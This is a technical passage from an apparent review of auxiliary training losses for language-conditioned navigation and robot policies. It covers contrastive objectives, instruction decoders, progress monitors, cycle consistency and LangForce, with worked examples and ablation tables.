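If every edit in the training data makes a sentence false, a model can learn to treat any edit as a change in meaning, even when the negatives sound natural. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) found that image-caption models trained this way gave low scores to altered captions whether or not the meaning had changed. Models trained on captions with swapped words also gave low scores to captions with replaced words, and vice versa.

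In navigation, such a model might reject "turn left at the couch" because the original instruction said "sofa". Using it as a reward would discourage the agent from acting correctly on unfamiliar wording, and using it as a filter would remove useful variety.

The remedy is to add hard positives, which are small edits that leave the instruction true. Zhao and colleagues did something similar by translating instructions into another language and back. Adding these paraphrases raised their model's AUC from 68.3% to 72.2% on instructions that people had tried to follow. But translation tends to change a whole sentence, whereas their direction and landmark swaps change only a few words, so a model could learn to treat only small changes as errors. It is safer to make both kinds of example with the same sort of edit, such as changing "sofa" to "couch" for a positive and to "table" for a negative.

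## Contrastive objectives that align instructions with trajectories

A contrastive objective compares one correct instruction-trajectory pair with many wrong ones. The wrong pairs usually require no extra data, because each instruction can be paired with the other trajectories in the same training batch. One network turns each instruction into a vector, called an embedding, and another does the same for each trajectory. Training pulls matching embeddings together and pushes the others apart, which is meant to make the instruction easier for a policy to use.

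### The InfoNCE loss

The usual choice is InfoNCE. In a batch of N pairs, let s_ij be the similarity between instruction i and trajectory j, normally the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The loss for instruction i is

L_i = −log [exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ)]

where the sum covers all N trajectories and τ is a setting called the temperature. The fraction is the probability of picking the right trajectory from the batch, so the loss works like a multiple-choice question. Most methods add the same loss with the roles exchanged, so that each trajectory also has to pick out its instruction.

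Take a batch of four with τ = 0.1, in which the correct trajectory has a similarity of 0.8.

| Similarities of the wrong trajectories | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.004 |

Replacing one hard negative with an easy one cuts the loss by a factor of 30. In the first batch, about 98% of the gradient on the wrong trajectories falls on the one with similarity 0.6. The encoders learn almost nothing from the second batch. Even a hundred more negatives at 0.1 would raise its loss only to 0.09, so the choice of negatives can matter more than their number. A higher temperature reduces the difference between hard and easy negatives. With τ = 1, the two losses would be 1.05 and 0.93.

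### CITL in navigation

Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Instruction-Trajectory Learning for Vision-Language Navigation*, added three contrastive losses to the training of existing agents. The method, CITL, has two coarse losses and a fine one:

- The trajectory loss compares routes with the same start and end. A route counts as a match for the shortest one if it has at most 1.2 times as many steps, and as a negative if it has at least 1.4 times as many.
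- The instruction loss compares an instruction with rewordings of it, which count as matches, and with versions whose steps are out of order or repeated.
- The sub-instruction loss draws neighbouring steps of an instruction together and separates steps that are further apart.

All three also use stored examples from earlier batches as negatives. Despite the method's name, each loss compares trajectories with trajectories or instructions with instructions. The agent still has to learn from its ordinary training how instructions relate to trajectories.

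CITL replaces InfoNCE with circle loss, which gives each pair an explicit weight. With a margin m of 0.25, a negative with similarity s has weight s + m, so one at 0.6 gets 0.85 and one at 0.1 gets 0.35. A filter then removes negatives that are too easy or suspiciously similar. It keeps those with similarities between

(lowest similarity of a match) − m and 1 − m

In the worked example, the limits are 0.55 and 0.75. The filter would keep the negative at 0.6, drop those at 0.2 and 0.1, and treat one at 0.9 as a probable match mislabeled as a negative.

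The ablations, in unseen R2R buildings, show how much this selection matters.

| Added losses | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 52.9% |
| Trajectory, InfoNCE | 57.5% | 52.6% |
| Trajectory, InfoNCE with filter | 59.2% | 54.1% |
| Trajectory, circle loss | 58.5% | 53.1% |
| Trajectory, circle loss with filter | 60.9% | 55.5% |
| Instruction, circle loss with filter | 61.0% | 55.2% |
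| Sub-instruction, circle loss with filter | 58.2% | 53.6% |
| All three, circle loss with filter | 62.1% | 55.8% |

InfoNCE without the filter produced almost no improvement. Each of the two coarse losses helped more than the fine one, and combining all three scored only about a point higher than the better coarse loss alone.

With the full training data, CITL raised three agents' success rates on R2R's final test from 51% to 54%, 57% to 61% and 63% to 64%. These agents are now obsolete, but a result on R4R, where the described route is not the shortest, is still useful. In unseen buildings, the agent's success rate rose from 41.2% to 44.4%, but it followed the described routes no more closely, with path fidelity (CLS) staying at 39.6%. The trajectory loss may be partly responsible, because it treats different routes between the same two points as equivalent.

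### Alignment losses for robot arms

*What Matters in Language Conditioned Robotic Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (Mees, Hermann and Burgard, 2022) compares several alignment losses on CALVIN's sequences of five instructions. The paper's policy, HULC, uses InfoNCE to match each instruction with a video of the behaviour.

| Alignment loss | Average instructions completed | All five completed |
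|---|---|---|
| None | 2.29 | 21.8% |
| Matching classifier | 2.29 | 20.9% |
| Predicting the instruction's embedding | 2.45 | 23.5% |
| Contrastive | 2.64 | 28.3% |

Mees and colleagues think the contrastive loss and the matching classifier performed differently because the classifier was trained on one wrong pair for each correct one, whereas the contrastive loss used every wrong pair in the batch. The robot returns to a neutral pose before each sequence, so the first task cannot be inferred from its pose. In an environment not used in training, however, the full method completed an average of only 0.67 instructions.

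*Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (Myers, He et al., 2023) introduces GRIF, a method for datasets in which most demonstrations have no instruction. GRIF represents a task as an embedding, computed from either an instruction or the first and last images of a demonstration. An InfoNCE loss aligns the two kinds of embedding on the labelled demonstrations. The policy can then also train on the unlabelled demonstrations, using their image embeddings, and a person can still command the robot in words.

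Using both images matters because an instruction such as "move the pan to the left" describes a change. When the researchers aligned language with the final image alone, the robot failed almost completely. With 7,000 labelled and 47,000 unlabelled demonstrations, the full method clearly beat four alternatives on 8 of 15 new instructions. One of these alternatives, an ordinary policy trained only on the labelled demonstrations, never succeeded. Performance dropped sharply without the contrastive loss, but that version also let the encoders change during policy training.

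GRIF did less well in a later comparison. *Temporal Representation Alignment* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained three policies on the same set of over 50,000 demonstrations, with 72,000 language annotations. Averaged over 13 real-robot tasks, most of which had several steps, an ordinary language-conditioned policy succeeded in 31% of trials and GRIF in 20%. Adding a second contrastive loss, which matches each image with a later one from the same demonstration, raised GRIF's success rate to 78%.

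GRIF's earlier advantage over the ordinary policy may therefore have come largely from the unlabelled data, which that policy could not use. The loss that produced the jump to 78% does not use language. It probably helps the robot combine familiar steps, which is useful but a different skill from telling instructions apart.

*Contrastive Representation Regularization for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) added a contrastive loss to GR00T N1.5, a VLA, and raised its success rate from 65.7% to 69.7% on RoboCasa and from 45.0% to 58.3% on a real robot. The result is well controlled, but the same caution applies, because the loss draws two examples together when the robot's arm is in a similar pose, whatever the instructions. A higher RoboCasa score is also little evidence of better instruction use, since Lian and colleagues' vision-only control did almost as well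 there as their full agent.

Recent navigation methods also use contrastive losses for other purposes. *Weakly-supervised VLM-guided Partial Contrastive Learning for Visual Language Navigation* (2025) matches images that contain the same objects, and *View Invariant Learning for Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2025) aims to make agents less dependent on their viewpoint. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) does compare instructions with paths, and uses their similarity to weight each generated instruction in training.

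### Two instructions for the same path

InfoNCE treats every instruction-trajectory pair in a batch as a mismatch except the recorded ones. R2R has three instructions for each path, and when two of them land in the same batch, the loss penalizes correct matches. Even a perfect encoder cannot get the loss for these examples below log 2, or about 0.69.

If the two paths are identical, they do little harm, because their embeddings are identical too and the encoder cannot separate them. Two recordings of the same robot task are a bigger problem because they differ in details such as the lighting or the exact wording, and the encoder can lower its loss by using those details to tell the recordings apart.

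HULC can treat a matching instruction and trajectory as a mismatch, because its loss counts only the recorded pairs as correct and CALVIN has only 34 subtasks. If all subtasks were equally common, an example in a batch of 32 would have a 60% chance of sharing its subtask with at least one other example.

Where task or path labels exist, the simplest remedy is to use them to exclude such pairs from the negatives. Another is to count the pairs as matches. *BIT-Nav* (2026) builds batches of 60 trajectories, in groups of ten that share a start and a goal, and treats the trajectories in each group as matches for one another. For instructions that describe a route, the groups should share the whole route, or the encoder will learn to ignore the route.

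A similarity cut-off like CITL's is possible without labels, but risky. "Turn left at the sofa" and "turn right at the sofa" differ by only one word, so the filter could discard the negatives the agent most needs.

### Batches that the scene alone can separate

Suppose every trajectory in a batch comes from a different kitchen and each instruction names objects found in only one kitchen. The encoder can then match every instruction to its trajectory by recognising the objects, without using any information about what the robot did.

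Information theory describes the problem precisely. As *CLIPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, explains, lowering InfoNCE raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the two things being matched. A trajectory contains both what the agent saw and what it did, so this information has two parts:

I(l; v, a) = I(l; v) + I(a; l | v)

The first part is the information the scene gives about the instruction, which is the source of the scene shortcut. The second is the information the action adds once the scene is known, and only this part requires the encoder to connect words with behaviour. If each instruction identifies its scene, a batch of eight shows how the batch's composition changes the balance between the two parts.

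| Trajectories in the batch | Lowest loss for an encoder that sees only the scene |
|---|---|
| Eight scenes, one task in each | 0 |
| Four scenes, two tasks in each | 0.69 |
| One scene, eight tasks | 2.08 |

The remedy is to draw negatives from the same scene. Myers and colleagues did this for GRIF with two data loaders. One supplied 128 trajectories in random order, and the other 128 in storage order, which kept trajectories from the same scene together. They explain that in an ordinary batch the encoder would just learn to tell tasks apart by the objects present. None of their ablations isolates this choice, so its effect on the robot's success is unknown. A quick check is to train a second encoder on only the first image of each trajectory. If its loss is nearly as low as the full encoder's, the batches need more negatives from the same scene.

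*OnlyAct* (2026), which learns to represent actions from unlabelled video, constructs both negatives and matches so that the background doesn't show which pair is correct. It takes hard negatives from another moment of the same video, and it makes matches by cutting out the moving region and pasting it onto a background from a different scene.

These methods need several tasks in each scene, which many robot datasets lack. *A³-VLA* (2026) instead finds negatives within a single image. It pulls the representation of the image region that shows the target toward that of the instruction and pushes the other regions' representations away. But if each scene has only one instruction, the network could still learn to pick out the scene's usual target without using the instruction, so the method still needs at least two instructions for the same image.

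### When the action head ignores the aligned encoder

Even a well-aligned encoder may not change what the agent does. The action head, which produces the policy's actions, receives both the aligned embedding and the view. If the view alone predicts the demonstrated action, the head can achieve a low imitation loss without using the embedding, and the contrastive loss does not train the head.

Jiang and colleagues probed π0.5 and found the requested object's name in it even when the robot reached for something else. They also estimated how much each kind of input contributed to the policy's actions. The instruction's share was about 26% to 28% on LIBERO, 10% on a real robot and under 2% on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. These estimates show an association but do not prove that a small share causes the failure.

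Some methods apply the contrast to the actions themselves. Lian and colleagues reward actions that are more probable with the instruction than without it. In *Entangle* (2026), the robot follows a human video instead of a sentence. Training uses InfoNCE to bring each predicted movement closer to the right demonstration than to other demonstrations of the same task.

The largest measured gains in following new requests come from a simpler loss that compares the objects in one image. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, call it linear-decodability supervision (LDS). It is a classification loss rather than InfoNCE, but it poses the same kind of choice between a right answer and plausible wrong ones:

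1. Take the first image of a recording and write instructions for several objects in it.
2. Mark where each object is.
3. Attach small linear classifiers to three layers of the policy, and train them to mark the requested object and reject the others.
4. Let this loss change the policy's own weights, while the original demonstrations continue to train its actions.
5. Remove the classifiers before using the robot.

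The new instructions need no matching actions. To see why having more than one matters, suppose that an image shows objects A and B. Compare the network's activity at A with its activity at B, first when the instruction names A and then when it names B. The two differences are

Δ_A = U + I and Δ_B = U − I

where U stays the same and I depends on the instruction. A classifier with weights w is right both times only if w·(U + I) > 0 and w·(U − I) < 0, which together require

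w·I > |w·U|

U alone could satisfy the classifier if it were given only the first instruction, but with both instructions, the part that depends on the words (I) has to determine the result. In one layer of OpenWAM, a world-action model, training increased the size of I from 3.4 to 14.1 and reduced U from 26.1 to 22.9.

Ji and colleagues also showed that I can affect behaviour. Amplifying I at the requested object's location, without retraining OpenWAM, raised success on a set of picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0%. The information could influence the actions but was too weak to determine them without amplification.

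They tested LDS on LIBERO-CF, a benchmark from *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) that asks for 50 alternative tasks in LIBERO scenes.

| Model | New requests completed | Requested object reached | Standard LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWAM | 5.1% → 65.1% | 14.4% → 90.3% | 94.0% → 89.2% |
| InternW0-Δ | 23.5% → 74.6% | 37.3% → 89.2% | 96.0% → 96.8% |
| LingBot-VA | 12.3% → 29.8% | 32.0% → 59.3% | 89.0% → 88.2% |

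Each model started from the same weights in both conditions, but the LDS version had 1,024 further training steps as well as the new labels. More imitation training alone seems unlikely to produce gains this large, though a control with equal training would settle this. Most of the test scenes also supplied labels for LDS. In scenes that supplied none, the success rate was 49.6% for OpenWAM, 67.7% for InternW0-Δ and 27.4% for LingBot-VA.

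A test on a real robot gives clearer evidence that the models used the words in their instructions. In the demonstrations, the robot pressed only a red button. The researchers then asked it to press a green or blue one. Without LDS, two of the three models never succeeded, and the third succeeded in 40% of trials. With LDS, all three succeeded in all ten trials.

Better alignment can damage motor skill. On picking tasks in a simulated test with two-armed robots, LDS raised the share of trials in which LingBot-VA reached the requested object from 10.0% to 88.4%. On placing tasks, however, the share of trials with a valid grasp fell from 95.2% to 64.4%, and the success rate fell from 14.4% to 13.2%. Ji and colleagues suspect that LingBot-VA's video and action parts share too many weights, so changing one disturbs the other.

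## Predicting the instruction and the progress made

An action head can fail to use the output of a well-aligned encoder, so some methods train a decoder, a network that predicts the instruction from what the agent saw and did. If the agent used the instruction, the decoder should be able to recover it. Related methods predict how much of the instruction the agent has completed.

### What a decoder's score measures

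Let q(l | a, v) be the probability that a decoder gives to the instruction after seeing the action and the view. Its average loss, −E[log q(l | a, v)], cannot be lower than H(l | v, a), the uncertainty that really remains, because no predictor does better on average than the true probabilities. Putting this into the definition of conditional mutual information gives

I(a; l | v) ≥ H(l | v) + E[log q(l | a, v)]

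for any decoder q. A better decoder raises the right-hand side, which reaches the true value when the decoder is perfect.

However, a decoder can score well by predicting the instruction from the scene, so its accuracy can be misleading, as the kitchens in the first section show.

| Tasks in the scene | What the decoder uses | Accuracy | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Scene only | 100% | 0 bits |
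| Two, split 90% to 10% | Scene only | 90% | 0 bits |
| Two, split 90% to 10% | Scene and action | 100% | 0.47 bits |
| Two, equally common | Scene and action | 100% | 1 bit |

The decoder's score should therefore be compared with that of a second decoder, r(l | v), that sees only the scene. The difference between their average log-probabilities estimates I(a; l | v), but it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. A badly trained r makes the difference too large, so the two decoders should have the same size and training.

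The effect of training the decoder also depends on where its input actions come from. If they come from the demonstrations, the dataset fixes I(a; l | v), and training the decoder only improves the estimate of it. The policy can benefit through layers it shares with the decoder, but those layers may just get better at predicting instructions from scenes.

If the actions come from the policy, the decoder's score can serve as a reward. Guessing from the scene then does less harm, because the scene-only score for a given instruction and starting view is the same whatever the agent does, so it cancels when training compares two routes. However, the policy could learn to encode the instruction in some arbitrary movement, which would make it sensitive to the words without being grounded. Training the decoder on human demonstrations and then freezing it limits this risk.

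### The matching critic

Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching (RCM) uses a frozen decoder in this way. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation*, call the decoder a matching critic and train it on human instructions and their paths. The navigation agent first learns by imitation. It then practises, and each attempt earns two rewards:

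- an environment reward for getting closer to the goal and for stopping within 3 metres of it
- the critic's probability of the original instruction given the agent's path, adjusted for the instruction's length

| Version | Success, seen buildings | Success, unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 67.4% | 42.5% |
| Environment reward only | 67.6% | 40.6% |
| Imitation only | 66.9% | 37.7% |

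The critic added about 2 points in unseen buildings and nothing in seen ones. One reason may be that its score is too coarse. In two illustrated examples, a successful path scored 0.53 and a path that ended 5.5 metres from the goal scored 0.54. The failed path matched most of the instruction but missed the laundry room at the end. Few of the words depend on the final location, so stopping in the wrong place lowers the score only a little.

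The critic seemed more useful for choosing between attempts. In a separate experiment, the agent practised in the unseen buildings without knowing where the goals were. It made several attempts at each instruction, then imitated the one the critic scored highest. This raised its success rate there from 42.5% to 61.3%. However, the experiment had no control agent that imitated randomly chosen attempts, so some of the gain may have come from getting to know the buildings.

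### The progress monitor

Ma, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Monitoring Navigation Agent via Auxiliary Progress Estimation*, wanted the agent to keep track of which part of the instruction it had reached. They added a progress monitor, a small network that predicts

y_t = 1 − d_t / d_0

where d_0 is the distance to the goal at the start and d_t the distance at step t. The target is 0 at the start, rises towards 1 near the goal, and becomes negative if the agent moves further away than it began. Training gives equal weight to the squared error of this prediction and the ordinary action loss.

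The monitor receives the agent's attention weights, which show how much each word influences the current step. Ma and colleagues reasoned that progress would be easy to estimate if the agent attended to the right words, so the loss should encourage correct attention.

| How the agent chooses its route in unseen buildings | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the most probable step each time | 42% | 44% |
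| Steps back when estimated progress falls | – | 46% |
| Keeps several candidate routes (beam search) | 49% | 57% |

As a training loss, the monitor had little effect, adding 2 points in unseen buildings and subtracting 2 in seen ones. Most of its benefit came from ranking candidate routes during the test by their probability multiplied by their estimated progress. Like the matching critic, the monitor was better at selecting routes than at changing the policy.

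### Four auxiliary tasks compared

AuxRN, from Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Vision-Language Navigation with Self-Supervised Auxiliary Reasoning Tasks*, adds four losses to the training of one agent:

- Retelling: predict the words of the instruction from the views along the path.
- Progress: predict the fraction of steps completed, t/T, where T is the length of the demonstrated path.
- Matching: decide whether the instruction belongs to the path or comes from another example in the batch.
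- Angle: predict the direction in which the agent will turn next.

| Added loss | Success, seen | Success, unseen | SPL, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 46.4% | 42.9% |
| Retelling | 60.9% | 49.3% | 45.2% |
| Progress | 60.4% | 48.6% | 44.7% |
| Matching | 56.5% | 48.0% | 44.1% |
| Angle | 60.6% | 47.9% | 43.8% |
| All four | 62.9% | 50.6% | 45.7% |

Retelling helped most, which fits the argument for reconstruction. But the angle loss, which doesn't involve predicting the instruction, still raised success in unseen buildings by 1.5 points, almost as much as matching. At least part of the benefit may therefore come from having any extra training signal.

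Better reconstruction did not mean better navigation, either. One version of retelling reused the agent's own encoding of the instruction to choose which views to look at. In unseen buildings, it predicted 38.5% of the words correctly, against 26.0% for the standard version, but its success rate was lower, at 48.2%. Zhu and colleagues suspect overfitting. Leakage is another possibility, because the shared encoding already contains information about the word the decoder must predict, and the choice of view could pass that information to the decoder.

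The two earlier methods did little for this stronger agent. A reward from a matching critic raised unseen success by 0.3 points but lowered seen success by 2.8. Adding Ma and colleagues' progress monitor raised unseen success by 0.2 points but lowered SPL. Changing the monitor's target from distance to step count hardly helped, leaving success at 46.7%. Success rose to 48.6% when Zhu and colleagues also replaced the squared error with a cross-entropy loss, so the form of the loss mattered more than the target.

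### Could a clock estimate progress?

Estimating progress may not require the agent to match its current view with the right words, although Zhu and colleagues argue that it does. If every route had six steps, the agent could calculate t/T exactly by counting steps, ignoring both the words and the images.

Routes of varying length make counting less accurate, but perhaps not by much. If routes of four, five and six steps are equally common, a counter that always predicts the average value of t/T for the current step has a mean error of 0.07. AuxRN's estimator had a mean error of 0.16 in unseen buildings. These errors come from different sets of routes, so they don't show that counting would beat AuxRN, but a small error is poor evidence that an estimator reads the instruction.

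Distance is a little harder to predict without using the instruction. As long as the agent stays on the shortest route, y_t is just the share of the route it has walked, and a measure of distance travelled could replace the step counter. After a wrong turn, y_t falls while the step count keeps rising, so the monitor has to detect the mistake. Ma and colleagues let their agent wander from the route during training, which provides such cases. In a familiar building, however, the agent could still rely on its memory of where routes usually end.

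The same problem persists in robotics. The review *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) finds that most of the progress models it evaluates track elapsed time rather than the state of the task when the two diverge. Such a model would score a robot as making progress even after it dropped the object.

A partial solution is to measure progress by events. *ALFRED* (2019), a benchmark of household tasks, trains one monitor on t/T and another on the share of sub-goals completed, such as picking up an object or heating it. In navigation, *Progress-Think* (2025) predicts which opening portion of the instruction the agent has completed. These targets depend less directly on time, but a model may still recognise the events, or a familiar route, from the images alone.

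Mismatched instructions deal with the words more directly. *ReWiND* (2025), a method for learning robot rewards, trains its estimate R to follow time on a matching video o and to stay at zero on an unrelated video o′:

Σ (R(o, l) − t/T)² + Σ R(o′, l)²

If matching and mismatched pairs are equally common, an estimator that uses only time does best by predicting t/2T, which gives a squared error of (t/2T)² on every example. An estimator can do better only by checking whether the instruction and video match. As with other negatives, the mismatched video should come from the same scene.

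*Progress Predicts Policy* (2026) also includes a term that favours the matching instruction, but weights it by how much of the demonstration has passed. The term is therefore weakest at the beginning, when the robot usually chooses its target. A simple check for any of these models is to train a second estimator on the step number alone, then swap the instruction and measure how far the original estimator's prediction falls.

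### Cycles between instructions and paths

The matching critic is fixed while the agent learns. *Counterfactual Cycle-Consistent Learning for Instruction Following and Generation in Vision-Language Navigation* (CCC; Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2022) instead trains three networks together: a speaker, a follower and a creator, which alters the environment.

The speaker and follower check each other in two cycles:

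- The path cycle starts with a path. The speaker describes it, and the follower should recover the path from the description.
- The instruction cycle starts with an instruction. The follower carries it out, and the speaker should recover the instruction from the resulting path.

The loss for each cycle is the negative log-probability of recovering the starting point. The path cycle needs no human instruction, so it also works on 17,000 randomly sampled paths that nobody has described.

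The creator mixes the visual features of the current scene with those of another real scene. For each feature v_k, it calculates a weight λ_k between 0 and 1 and produces

λ_k v_k + (1 − λ_k) g_k

where g_k is a blend of features from the other scene. One loss pushes the weights towards 0, so that the creator replaces as much as possible. Another penalises changes that make the scene inconsistent with the instruction and path. Ideally, the sofa that the instruction mentions stays and the irrelevant furniture changes.

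| Version | Success in unseen buildings |
|---|---|
| Baseline, trained separately | 29.9% |
| Instruction cycle | 28.6% |
| Path cycle | 33.2% |
| Both cycles | 35.1% |
| Both cycles and undescribed paths | 37.7% |
| Altered environments, no cycles | 41.7% |
| Everything | 43.5% |

The instruction cycle is the closest to the reconstruction bound, but used alone, it slightly lowered success. The altered environments improved results more than both cycles combined, and adding them alone produced most of the final gain. The comparison between altered environments and random masking is unusable because the published row for masking repeats the baseline's figures exactly on all ten measures.

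Changing irrelevant furniture can weaken the agent's link between a particular house and a remembered route, but it cannot teach the agent to choose between instructions, because the original path stays correct.

Training a speaker and follower together can also lead them to develop a private code. If the speaker called every left turn "the kitchen" and the follower learned to turn left at that word, they would complete the cycle perfectly even though the instructions were wrong. CCC guards against this by continuing to train both networks on human instructions. The speaker's text improved. When 25 students compared instructions from three speakers, they preferred CCC's 68.6% of the time.

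### LangForce's objective

The most direct attempt to apply the information argument to robot policies is LangForce, the method of Lian and colleagues. It starts from an identity that follows from Bayes' rule:

log [π(a | v, l) / p(a | v)] = log p(l | a, v) − log p(l | v)

The left-hand side is large when the instruction makes the demonstrated action more probable. The right-hand side is large when the action helps identify the instruction. Both sides equal I(a; l | v) when averaged over the data with the true probabilities. The right-hand side is also the comparison of decoders described above, since it subtracts a scene-only score.

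Lian and colleagues add 64 latent action queries to the vision-language model to separate the information the policy has with the instruction from what it has without it. These queries are learned tokens that collect information for the action head, which receives nothing else from the model. Each token can use only what comes before it, so the order of the input determines what the queries contain.

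| Branch | Order of the input | What the queries can see |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-only | Image, queries, instruction | Image |
| Full | Image, instruction, queries | Image and instruction |

The action head learns to predict the demonstrated action from each set of queries. The vision-only action loss changes the action head but not the vision-language model, to avoid teaching the model visual shortcuts. The complete loss is

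(1 − λ) L_full + λ L_vision − β L_LLR

where L_LLR is the log-likelihood-ratio term, λ is 0.3 and β is 0.1. The robot runs only the full branch, so the method adds no cost after training.

### LangForce's results

In SimplerEnv, the full method raised success from 55.2% to 66.5%. The ablations divide the gain between its parts.

| Version | Success in SimplerEnv |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.2% |
| Baseline with a loss for predicting the instruction from the image | 56.9% |
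| Queries only | 57.5% |
| Queries and both branches, no ratio term (β = 0) | 61.3% |
| Queries and ratio term, no vision-only action loss (λ = 0) | 63.3% |
| Full method | 66.5% |

The ratio term adds about 5 points at the chosen setting, but the gain depends on the weight. At β = 0.3, success was 61.6%, about the same as without the term.

On RoboCasa, where the instructions make little difference to success, LangForce raised the success rate from 47.8% to 52.6%. The pattern across tasks does not suggest that it did so by using the instructions better. On the four tasks that begin with an object on a plate, the baseline beat the vision-only control by 16.5 points, so the instructions probably mattered there. LangForce only matched the baseline on those tasks, at 58.5%. It gained 8 points on the five tasks that begin with a tray, where the control beat the baseline.

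The real-robot trials used a Franka arm, with 100 demonstrations for each block colour or vegetable.

| Test | Baseline | LangForce |
|---|---|---|
| One block, familiar colour | 21/30 | 25/30 |
| Two blocks, familiar colours | 14/30 | 18/30 |
| Three blocks, familiar colours | 9/30 | 14/30 |
| One block, unseen colour | 2/30 | 9/30 |
| Two blocks, unseen colour | 0/30 | 3/30 |
| Four vegetables, one requested at a time | 71/120 | 97/120 |

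In the block task, the robot has to put all the blocks in a box, so it may not need the words to choose among them. The vegetable test is more informative because the demonstrations of all four vegetables share a scene. The gain on that test is large, from 59% to 81%, but the counts do not separate wrong choices from failed grasps. None of these experiments tests the instruction shortcut, because none moves familiar targets while keeping the instruction the same.

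### What the ratio term computes

Lian and colleagues' derivation calls for a decoder that sees the action. Their implemented term is different:

L_LLR = log p(l | v, Q_v) − sg[log p(l | v)]

Here Q_v stands for the queries in the vision-only branch, and sg means that training treats the bracketed value as a constant. Lian and colleagues describe Q_v as carrying information about the action, but these queries depend only on the image, so they can represent the actions usual in the scene but not the action this instruction requires. Once v is known, Q_v adds no information about l.

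In a kitchen where the drawer and stove tasks are equally common, the demonstrated action at the first frame identifies the instruction, so the quantity in the derivation averages 1 bit. Q_v is the same for both tasks, so a decoder that reads it can do no better than chance. With ideal decoders, the implemented term averages 0. In practice it can be positive if the first decoder is better trained than the second, but a positive value would not measure any dependence of actions on words.

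The subtraction doesn't affect training either, because the subtracted term is a constant and has no gradient. Maximising L_LLR as written changes the weights exactly as maximising log p(l | v, Q_v) would, which is an ordinary loss for predicting the instruction from the scene, with the queries as an additional route for the information. Removing the subtracted term should give the same policy, apart from random variation. An ablation could easily test this.

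The loss could still help by training the queries, which the full branch also uses, to extract features that matter for the possible tasks. It may also preserve the vision-language model's ability to process text. Lian and colleagues report that LangForce could still answer ordinary written questions after robot training, while the baseline produced gibberish.

They argue that the gain does not come from predicting instructions from images, since adding that loss to the baseline gave only 56.9%. But that control also lacked the queries and the second branch, so it does not isolate the effect of the ratio term. The control also behaved differently in conversation, answering a question about what an LLM is with an instruction to pick up broccoli. The experiments show that the full method outperforms the baseline in SimplerEnv, but not that it does so by increasing I(a; l | v).

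Lian and colleagues also measured how well the models predict the instruction from the image, and the result is equally hard to interpret. On LIBERO-Goal, LangForce's average loss was 9.47 nats per token, against 8.51 for the baseline (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They take the higher loss to mean that LangForce preserves the real uncertainty about the task. But ten equally likely instructions have a total entropy of ln 10, or 2.3 nats for the whole sentence. Both models therefore predict the instructions poorly, and a larger error is not evidence of better calibrated uncertainty.

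Using the queries from the full branch would not fix the term, because they already contain information from the instruction and could pass it straight to the decoder. The decoder would need an action as input instead. Given the demonstrated action, it would estimate the right quantity but would not directly change the policy. To change the policy directly, it would have to score actions that the policy itself produces, as the matching critic does.

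Even a correct estimate could do little where H(l | v) is near zero, because the limit that Xu and colleagues derived for the imitation loss also applies to the average ratio. An auxiliary loss cannot supply an example of a new task in a familiar scene, but it might still preserve useful language skills from pretraining and so favour one of several policies that fit the training data equally well.

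### Hiding the scene from the decoder

A decoder that receives only the actions cannot infer the instruction from the image. *Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in SALT, a method for turning a robot's movements into discrete codes that a VLA can predict. An ordinary tokenizer learns codes from which it can rebuild the movements accurately. SALT adds a second loss that requires a frozen language model to generate the instruction from the codes of the whole episode.

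The motivation is that movements contain information about verbs that still images miss. On BridgeV2, a collection of real-robot recordings, adding the movement to the first and last frames gave 0.059 bits more information about the verb. Adding the frames to the movement gave 0.282 bits more, so the frames supplied most of the information that came from only one source.

Policies trained with SALT's codes succeeded in 71.9% of 96 SimplerEnv episodes, compared with 42.7% for policies trained with codes from the same tokenizer without the language loss. The comparison is well controlled, since only that loss differed. The codes also became more specific, with one accompanying the verb "flip" in 98% of its uses.

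The scene shortcut remains in the data even when the image is hidden. If one cabinet always appears with "open the cabinet", a model can still predict the instruction from the opening movement, and a policy can still predict that movement from the cabinet alone. SALT measures I(a; l) without conditioning on the scene, and it leaves the policy's training unchanged. It gives the policy a better vocabulary for actions, which may make instructions easier to learn when the policy needs them to predict the actions in the data.

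## Supervising sub-instructions and words

Most of the losses described so far treat the instruction as a single unit. But a route description contains several requests, and the agent has to work out for itself which words apply to which step. One example, simplified from *Landmark-RxR* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2021), is a six-step route with three requests. The step numbers are invented.

| Segment | Steps | Landmark at the end | Word to match with the image |
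|---|---|---|---|
| "Go forward onto the carpet" | 1 | Carpet | "carpet" |
| "Leave the room through the open door" | 2–3 | Door | "door" |
| "Turn left and go down to the last step" | 4–6 | Bottom of the stairs | "step" |

Six steps can be divided among the segments in ten ways if the segments come in order and each covers at least one step. A reward for reaching the goal is the same for all ten. If the agent takes a wrong turn at step 4, the missing reward also counts against steps 1 to 3, which were correct. Imitation shows the agent the right action at every step, but not which words call for it. Segment boundaries supply the correct division, and word labels show what the agent should look for.

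Training on separate segments also makes some actions depend on the instruction. At the door, an agent given only the second segment should stop, while one given the whole instruction should continue. If the two cases are equally common, the instruction supplies 1 bit of information about the correct action at that point. This training doesn't help the agent choose between left and right, which still requires examples of different routes from the same view.

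### Training on segments

Navigation researchers did most of this work in 2020 and 2021. Their agents are now obsolete, but their ablations are still useful.

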